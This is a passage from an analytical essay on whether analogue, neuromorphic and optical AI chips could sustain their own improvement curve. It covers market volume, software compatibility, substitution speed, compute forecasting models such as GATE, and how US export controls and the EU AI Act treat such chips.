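Storing more bits in each cell can produce a few useful improvements, but not decades of growth. Moving from 4 to 5 bits per cell stores only 25% more data, but doubles the number of levels the cell must keep apart, from 16 to 32. Narrower number formats have helped GPUs in a similarly limited way.

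### Volume and factories

A technology can have a plausible way to improve and still fail because too few people buy the first versions. Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint in 2015 as a memory nearly as fast as DRAM that would keep its data without power. It stored data with phase-change materials, as several analogue AI chips do. The design allowed for more layers over time, but according to the news site Blocks and Files it launched with two, when vertical flash already had about 32.

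Intel sold this memory as Optane. Smith (2022) reports in *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business* that it always cost more per bit than flash. As a replacement for main memory, it cost as much as DRAM and was slower. Intel had hoped that storage drives would create enough demand to bring costs down. But the standard connection for such drives was too slow for the memory to reach its full speed, and buyers would not pay much extra for a small gain.

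TechTarget's *Understand the Intel Optane shutdown* compares this with the early years of flash. A simple flash chip has always needed about half the area of a DRAM chip with the same capacity and process, but flash did not become cheaper than DRAM until 2004. By then, flash production had reached a third of DRAM production, measured in silicon wafers. Optane never came close to that volume. Intel's first phase-change chip dated from 1970, but the company did not sell the version meant to replace main memory until 2019. It ended the business in 2022 after losing an estimated $7 billion.

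3D XPoint was also vulnerable because only one factory produced it. Micron, which owned the factory, gave up on the technology and sold the building to Texas Instruments. Customers of an unusual AI chip would face a similar risk if a single supplier controlled its special memory. Designs that use ordinary SRAM avoid this problem because many factories can make them, and sales of other products pay for improvements to the process.

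Analogue neural network chips had already failed once. Intel's ETANN, introduced in 1989, stored about 10,000 weights as electric charge in cells similar to flash memory. CPUs, which Owens and colleagues say gained 1.4-fold a year, would have closed even a 10-fold lead in about seven years, and there was no consumer market to pay for new versions of the analogue chips.

The market is the biggest difference today. In the 1990s, few companies had a profitable use for neural networks, so ETANN had few potential customers. AI companies now spend enough to support several kinds of chip, but that money also pays for faster progress in GPUs, so an analogue chip faces a much stronger competitor than ETANN did.

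### Whole systems and changing models

When only part of a computer follows a new performance curve, the whole computer improves more slowly than that part. In the *SMART-AIMC* simulations, a sevenfold energy saving in the arrays became a 3.8-fold saving overall, which implies that the work left to digital circuits took about 14% of the digital chip's energy.

If the arrays became twice as efficient, the total saving would rise from 3.8-fold to 5.0-fold, and another doubling would raise it to 5.8-fold. Improving the arrays alone could never raise it above about 7-fold. A team could therefore report steady exponential improvement in its arrays while the advantage of the complete chip levelled off. To follow its own performance curve, a system also needs improvements in memory, attention and data movement.

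Changes in AI models can also move work towards or away from the new hardware. If the digital part in this example doubled, perhaps because users had longer conversations, the saving would fall from 3.8-fold to 2.8-fold. Models that replaced attention with a small fixed memory would increase the saving. If a chip takes ten years to develop, nobody can know which kind of model will be common when it is ready.

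Matrix multiplication has been a fairly safe operation to design chips around, since it has stayed central to neural networks through many changes in design. *On the Basis of Brain* (Prytkova and Vannuccini, 2020) cites a stricter test for AI processors, which is that they should be able to run many kinds of neural network and stay fast and efficient on each. An analogue chip that handles attention with ordinary digital circuits passes the first part of the test but may fail the second.

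### The cost of running less software

Prytkova and Vannuccini, two economists, also built a model of how much better a chip must be if it can run only some of the available software. They define a chip's value as its efficiency (operations per second per watt) multiplied by the share of available software it can run.

Suppose developers wrote a share *s*ᵢ of all programs for the established chip and the remaining share *s*ⱼ for the newcomer. The established chip can also run a fraction *ρ*ᵢ of the newcomer's programs, and the newcomer a fraction *ρ*ⱼ of the established chip's. If the newcomer is *k* times as efficient, the two chips have equal value when

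*k* = (*s*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*s*ⱼ) / (*s*ⱼ + *ρ*ⱼ*s*ᵢ).

The numerator is the share of software that runs on the established chip, and the denominator is the share that runs on the newcomer. In the first of two examples, 10% of programs are for the newcomer. The newcomer can also run 5% of the other programs, and the established chip can run 30% of the newcomer's. The newcomer must then be (0.9 + 0.03) / (0.1 + 0.045), or 6.4, times as efficient as the established chip. In the second example, the newcomer's percentages double to 20% and 10%, and the requirement falls to 3.1 times.

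The table separates the two changes and adds cases in which the newcomer can run many more of the established chip's programs.

| Programs written for the newcomer | Established chip's programs it can also run | Efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6.4× |
| 10% | 10% | 4.9× |
| 20% | 5% | 3.6× |
| 20% | 10% | 3.1× |
| 10% | 50% | 1.7× |
| 10% | 90% | 1.0× |

Prytkova and Vannuccini chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to describe real chips. Their model also gives all software equal weight, although most buyers use little of it. A cloud company that wants a chip only for language models does not need it to run spreadsheets, so the newcomer's share of the software useful to that company could be close to 100%, as it was for Google's first TPU.

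Buyers' needs also affect how the market divides. In the model, the two companies compete on price, and the established chip's market share is

1/2 + (*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ) / 6*d*,

where *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ are the values of the two chips and *d* measures how much buyers lose if a chip does not suit their particular work. Take the 6.4-fold example, but with a newcomer that is only three times as efficient. If *d* is 1, it still wins 42% of the market. If *d* is 0.2, it wins only 9%. Specialised chips therefore have a better chance where customers' needs differ widely, as they do among sensors, robots and phones. Large data centres that all run similar language models leave less room for a chip with a lower overall value.

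AI coding tools could lower the software barrier by translating programs for the new chip. In the table, raising the share of translated programs from 5% to 50% cuts the required efficiency from 6.4-fold to 1.7-fold. AI agents are well suited to this work because they can check a new program's output against the old one's. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 per line, the money saved would be small compared with the cost of designing a data-centre chip. The time saved could matter more, because a chip's lead disappears quickly.

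AI-written software probably helps new digital chips most. A noisy analogue chip gives slightly different results each time, so a programmer or AI agent cannot check code simply by testing whether two outputs are identical. The model may also need retraining to tolerate the noise, and a spiking chip may need a different model. NVIDIA and its digital rivals can use the same AI tools. AI-written software therefore makes it easier to switch away from NVIDIA, but it does not favour analogue or neuromorphic chips over other alternatives.

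Established companies can respond by copying the newcomer's functions. Intel, for example, added instructions for neural networks to its CPUs. Prytkova and Vannuccini think the industry could either split into separate markets for specialised chips or combine several kinds of processor in one product. An analogue circuit might succeed as a component of a combined product, but Amdahl's law would then limit its effect on the whole.

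### Why replacement can take more than a decade

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) studied how quickly better technologies replaced older ones in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. It covered all ten new generations of lithography equipment that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer details than its predecessor from the start, and chip makers were eager for this improvement. Yet some took over within a few years and others never did.

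The explanation is that a new machine may depend on other products that are not ready, such as the masks that carry the circuit pattern or the light-sensitive coating on the silicon, and engineers may find ways to keep improving the old machine. Adner and Kapoor interviewed 32 experts, counted technical articles about problems with masks and coatings, and measured how much each older generation improved after its rival arrived.

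| Missing pieces for the new technology | Room to improve the old one | Time to overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | 3 years on average (four cases) |
| Few | Much | 7 years (one case) |
| Many | Little | Never (two cases) |
| Many | Much | Over 11 years on average; one never did (three cases) |

One slow case was a machine that used 248 nm ultraviolet light. It needed a new kind of coating, and the number of articles about this problem peaked six years after the machine went on sale. During that time, better masks allowed the older machines to print details of 350 nm instead of 500 nm. The new machine took 11 years to become the market leader.

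The two failures in the third row, electron-beam and X-ray machines, had a different cause. The older technology had little room to improve, but another new technology overtook it before developers had solved the problems with these machines. Similarly, if progress in GPUs slowed, some other digital design could benefit before analogue chips were ready.

Ten cases from one industry are a small sample. Adner and Kapoor also measured the old technology's potential by the improvements that engineers actually made, and buyers' decisions could have influenced those improvements. Still, the framework fits AI chips well. Analogue and neuromorphic chips still need better converters, software or suitable models, and digital chips have considerable room to improve. This combination led to the slowest replacements in lithography. SRAM-based analogue chips face fewer obstacles because ordinary factories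 can make them, so they might spread sooner if they keep their advantage in complete systems.

### A curve driven by neuroscience

James Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories argues in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017) that knowledge of the brain could be another source of long-term improvement in computing, as materials science was for Moore's law. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown exponentially, partly because smaller transistors led to better sensors. More data could improve theories of the brain, which could lead to better algorithms and chips, and these would help researchers analyse more brain data.

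Aimone recognises that a single gain in efficiency would not be enough, so proposes a series of advances based on different parts of the brain, each building on the ones before. Today's deep learning would be followed by networks that make better use of time, then by networks in which expectations guide perception, and later by systems for memory, decisions and self-organisation.

There is no agreed way to measure such progress. Gordon Moore could count the components on a chip, but Aimone acknowledges that nothing comparable exists for brain-inspired algorithms. One suggestion is to measure how much high-quality training data an algorithm needs. That would be useful, but it measures learning rather than hardware, since an algorithm that needed half as much data could run just as well on a GPU as on a neuromorphic chip.

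The link from neuroscience to computing also looks weak so far. By Aimone's own account, deep learning drew mainly on ideas about the brain from the 1940s and 1950s, so the large amount of recent brain data cannot explain its success. The proposal would produce a separate hardware curve only if new discoveries about the brain repeatedly led to algorithms that work much better than existing ones but run poorly on GPUs. Neuromorphic chips would then have a growing advantage, even if their circuits improved no faster than those of other chips.

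### Which chips come closest

No analogue or neuromorphic technology currently meets all the conditions for a strong separate performance curve. The obstacles differ between technologies, as do the results that would change this judgement.

| Technology | Possible source of continued improvement | Main obstacle | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue SRAM | Better converters and circuit designs | SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking | Several products with growing savings on whole language models |
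| Analogue 3D NAND | More layers, paid for by the storage market | Large surrounding circuits and inefficient arithmetic | Rising capacity and efficiency over several generations |
| Phase-change and resistive memory | More precise cells that need less current | No large market to bring down costs | A second mass-market use for the same cells |
| Digital neuromorphic chips | New algorithms that skip more work | They depend on the same transistors as GPUs | Popular models that run much better on these chips than on GPUs |
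| Optical processors | More colours of light in parallel | No compact optical memory, and devices that cannot shrink much | Savings that include the laser, converters and memory |

Analogue 3D NAND comes closest to having its own performance curve, because adding layers has worked for more than a decade and another industry pays for it. The gains would most likely be in capacity. If the number of layers keeps growing by 24% a year, as it has since 2013, a chip of the same area could hold about nine times as many weights after ten years. Devices that serve one user at a time could then run much larger models, even if GPUs remained better for training and for busy data centres.

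## What a new kind of chip would change in forecasts of AI computing power

Better chips supply only a small part of the fivefold annual growth in the computing power used to train leading language models. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much training computation as it did a year earlier. This is close to the 49% growth in chips' performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, spending on more chips and longer runs accounts for 78% of the growth (ln 3.5 / ln 5), and cheaper computation for the other 22%.

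Better chips matter more for the world's total supply of AI computing power. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, spending on chips must be growing about 68% a year, and better chips account for 44% of the growth in supply.

The computing power used by the largest training run cannot grow twice as fast as the total supply forever. If that run used 2% of all AI computing power today (an illustrative figure) and its share doubled every year, it would need the entire supply in less than six years. Growth in training will have to slow towards the growth in supply, and better chips will then account for a larger part of the growth in training.

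### What a one-time gain is worth

Suppose a new chip cuts part of the cost of AI computing to a tenth, and that part was a fraction *f* of the total. By Amdahl's law, each dollar then buys *G* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/10) times as much computing. If computing power would otherwise have grown *k*-fold a year, the gain equals ln *G* / ln *k* years of growth.

| Share of costs that becomes ten times cheaper | Training trend (5× a year) | Growth in chip supply (2.5× a year) | Better chips only (1.49× a year) |
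|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0 years | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Half | 4.5 months | 8 months | 1.5 years |

The same invention is worth four times as many years of growth in computing power in the last column, where spending has stopped growing, as in the first. If spending grew 20% a year and chips kept improving at their recent rate, a tenfold cut in all costs would be worth about four years of growth.

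A tenfold gain is a generous assumption for existing chips. In the earlier estimates, GPUs in a busy data centre used 1.1 to 1.2 times as much energy as analogue chips, a saving equal to three to six weeks of growth in training compute at the trend rate. The 1.7-fold gain estimated for the arithmetic in partly analogue training equals four months. Even these figures are too high if the chips save energy but cost as much to buy as GPUs.

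### When money or electricity runs short

An H100 costs about $30,000, and its electricity over five years costs about $3,000. A chip with the same price and speed that used a tenth of the electricity would reduce the total from $33,000 to $30,300. That saving is equivalent to 19 days of growth in training compute, or somewhat more if cheaper cooling and power equipment are included.

The same chip would be far more valuable to a company that could not get more electricity, because the company could run ten times as many chips on its existing supply if it could afford them. A company that was short of money instead would need chips that were cheaper to make. Analogue and neuromorphic chips would therefore help more with a shortage of power than with a shortage of money, because their claimed advantages are mostly in energy.

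By late 2026, neither shortage had stopped the growth. But five companies planned $828 billion of capital spending for 2026, and if that grew 68% a year, it would reach about $6.6 trillion in 2030, roughly 5% of the world's economic output. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, they would rise 150-fold over the same four years. Investors have already shown some doubt. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on the spending plans reported a $1 trillion fall in the stock market.

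The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes use. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months. The trend in computing power used for training implies a 6.5-fold increase over the same period. Developers could make up the difference by training for longer or across several sites. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Power is therefore more likely to slow growth over the next few years than to stop it.

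### How forecasting models treat hardware

The simplest forecasts extend a fixed trend. Four more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training computation by 625. The industry roadmap implies that energy efficiency will improve by 17% a year. If performance per dollar grew only that fast and spending still grew 3.5-fold a year, training computation would grow about 280-fold over the same period, leaving it only six months behind the fivefold trend. In such a forecast, a new technology can enter as a one-time jump or as a higher growth rate from a given date. The forecaster has to choose both the size and the date of the change, because nothing in the model determines them.

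*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, instead makes hardware progress depend on research spending. In slightly simplified notation, the growth rate of hardware efficiency *H*, the computing power that a dollar buys, is

*θ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × *R*^*λ* × (log *H*max − log *H*) / (log *H*max − log *H*₀).

*R* is research spending, *θ* sets how productive research is, and *λ* determines how much extra spending helps. If *φ* is positive, improvements get harder to find as hardware gets better. If *φ* and *λ* are equal, research spending must grow 49% a year to keep hardware improving by 49% a year. The last factor slows progress as hardware approaches its maximum efficiency, *H*max, from its starting level, *H*₀.

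A new technology could raise *H* at once, make research more productive, or raise the maximum. Raising the maximum would make little difference at first. If the first three factors together would give 49% growth a year, hardware improves 21-fold in ten years with a maximum of 1,000 times today's efficiency, and 25-fold with a maximum of 10,000 times. A technology with a distant physical limit would therefore change a ten-year forecast little unless it also improved quickly.

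*GATE* also limits how fast a better chip can spread. Better software speeds up every existing chip, but better hardware affects only new purchases, while about 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Rapid expansion also costs more per unit, because factories and suppliers cannot grow overnight. If *x* is the capacity added in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock, the required spending is

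*s* = ((1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1) / (*χa*),

where *s* is measured as a multiple of what the stock would cost at current chip prices. The constants *a* and *χ* set how quickly costs rise, and the model's designers consider values of *χ* above 2.

With illustrative values of 1 for *a* and 2.5 for *χ*, adding 1.5 times the existing capacity takes spending of 3.6. If chips suddenly became ten times better, the same dollars would count as 36 but add only 5.0 times the existing capacity, so the tenfold gain would shrink to 3.4-fold in that year. This estimate seems too pessimistic for a chip that existing factories could make in the same numbers as current chips. It is more plausible for chips that need a new kind of memory and new factories, which take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build.

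The model caps the world's computing power at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, based on the best efficiency that Ho and colleagues thought digital chips could reach and 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives. This cap hardly matters here, because it is over four billion times the capacity of Colossus 2. The model's single value for hardware efficiency is a more serious weakness for judging new chips, because it cannot represent a chip that is good at running AI models but bad at training them.

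Other forecasters have argued that hardware progress will slow. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They gave a 16% chance to one of these steps, that running such an AI would cost less than $25 an hour. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years, because they saw no real successor to the transistor. Sanders had researched several candidates, including magnetic, photonic and reversible computing.

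A 100-fold gain in 15 years is 36% a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's uncertainty range for recent growth. Growth at the central estimate of 49% would produce a gain four times as large over the same period. The two forecasters have also been right about the transistor so far, since leading AI models still run on digital chips.

Their hardware forecast was reasonable, but it supports their conclusion much less than it seemed to in 2023. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This faster progress came from a new way of training and using models on the same kind of chip. A successor to the transistor would raise the 16% in their calculation, but better software can raise it too.

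### AI systems that design chips

AI could speed up hardware progress by doing some of the research. In *GATE*'s equation, this has the same effect as more research spending. If AI made each research dollar ten times as productive and *λ* was 0.3 (again an illustrative value), the growth rate would double, so chips would make two years' progress in one. Chips that had improved 49% a year would improve about 120% a year, at least until the easier ideas ran out.

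Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would help this much, because well-known physical laws limit the energy efficiency of chips. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement leaves more room for progress than that doubt suggests. Development time may be a tighter limit than physics. According to *Defying Moore*, going from writing a chip's logic to having a working chip typically takes about 18 months. AI can shorten the design work, but factories still have to make the chip and engineers have to test it.

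Cheaper design would help specialised chips in particular. In the earlier example, a chip that cost $500 million to design and was twice as fast as a GPU needed about 174,000 sales to break even. If AI cut the design cost to $50 million, about 17,400 would be enough. This would benefit analogue and neuromorphic companies, but also every start-up with a digital design.

AI will probably help digital chips first. A program can simulate digital logic exactly and check thousands of designs in a day, whereas engineers have to measure the noise and drift of a new memory cell on real devices. If digital chips improved 120% a year, a rival that started with a tenfold lead and did not improve would lose that lead in about three years instead of nearly six.

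### Rules written for digital chips

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, and its first rules explicitly covered analogue ones. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Analogue operations counted as 8-bit, so an analogue chip reached 4,800 at 600 trillion operations per second. The rule listed memristors (a group that includes resistive memory), optical processors and spiking units.

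A revision a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), removed the analogue clause and the condition on data exchange. It applies to chips with "one or more digital processing units" and uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per input

A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. However, that area includes only silicon with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which are used at advanced nodes.

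It is unclear how the 2023 text treats analogue chips. It may cover them, because nearly all contain some digital circuits, the formula adds up all the processing units, and a note still lists in-memory processors. But an analogue voltage has no number of bits to put into the formula. Anatrix's AX100, which solves equations, is even harder to classify because it has no obvious rate of multiply-accumulates. Later rules have amended the entry.

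Even if officials count analogue operations in full, chips from older factories have an advantage. A data-centre chip that does 590 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,720. If it is made with advanced transistors, it needs a licence unless its performance is spread over more than 2,950 square millimetres, nearly four full-size dies. An equally fast analogue chip made with 28 nm planar transistors has no area to count, so the density limits do not seem to apply. Eight of these analogue chips would match the peak speed of a B200, whose TPP is about 36,000.

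Chip factories face similar rules. A customer can lie about a chip's speed, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) relies more on facts that others can check. A factory always knows which process node it is using, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip. An earlier warning sign was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. An analogue chip made in an older factory, with its weights stored in flash cells, might not raise suspicion on any of these grounds.

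The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and restricts chip exports to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12 million. That equals about 330 B200s, which could train Llama 3 70B in a little over three months at peak speed. The limit applies only to chips that existing controls already cover, so it would not restrict a new kind of chip that fell outside those controls.

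Analogue chips would also complicate laws that regulate AI models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An analogue multiplication is not a floating-point operation, so regulators would need a conversion rule, and its details would matter. The 2022 American definition, for example, counted 2*N* − 1 operations for *N* inputs and treated each weight as another input. Under a literal reading, a column that multiplies 256 inputs by 256 weights performs 1,023 operations, about twice the usual count of 512.

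The larger concern is that China could build good AI chips without advanced factories. American controls work mainly by denying China chips and chipmaking equipment, so they cannot stop a Chinese company from selling a Chinese-made chip at home. Anatrix says manufacturers can make the AX100 with mature processes, and Global Times reports that it took about a year to turn published university research into a chip. Tighter controls would increase the reward for such work. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that Chinese analysts expect demand for affordable AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips.

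I doubt that analogue chips will weaken the controls much in the next few years. Nobody has trained a large model on them, so they are not a way around limits on training. They could help China run models, especially if dense flash replaced high-bandwidth memory, but their measured advantage is small when many users share the weights. Older factories could also make better digital chips. *Defying Moore* simulates one such design at 12 nm, a node chosen partly because, according to the article, the restrictions on China begin there.

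Smuggling is a much larger gap for now. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. Assuming roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be about 750,000 GPUs. An analogue industry would need many years to supply as much computing power. Explicitly counting analogue operations again would still be an easy precaution, since the 2022 rule already contains a workable definition.

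### Signs to watch

The thresholds in this table are rough judgements based on the calculations above and in earlier sections.

| Date | Sign | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| After 19 January 2027, when comments on the new export rule close | The US again counts analogue operations explicitly | Less risk that such chips escape the controls |
| January 2028 | Hyperion has less than half of its expected 3.7 million H100-equivalents | Electricity or construction is a tighter limit, so efficient chips are worth more |
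| End of 2028 | Performance per dollar of digital chips has grown less than 20% a year for two years | New technologies have more time to catch up |
| End of 2028 | In an independent test with at least 64 users, a complete analogue system runs a model with 7 billion weights on a third of the energy of the best digital chip on sale | Forecasts for running models should include a one-time gain |
| End of 2029 | Customers buy 100,000 analogue or neuromorphic data-centre chips in a year | Sales are large enough to pay for further generations |
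| End of 2030 | A successor is twice as efficient on whole models, with its digital circuits on the same node | Forecasts could include a faster growth rate as well as a jump |
| End of 2030 | A network with 100 million weights, about 500 times the current record, learns entirely on analogue hardware | Forecasts of training should include analogue chips |

A slowdown in digital chips would be the easiest sign to misread, because performance per dollar rises in jumps. A forecaster should wait until buyers have moved to a new generation before concluding that progress has slowed. Growth in spending matters as much. If training costs began to rise by less than 50% a year, better chips would account for about half or more of the remaining growth in computing power, and a tenfold gain in performance per dollar would equal almost three years of growth at that slower rate.
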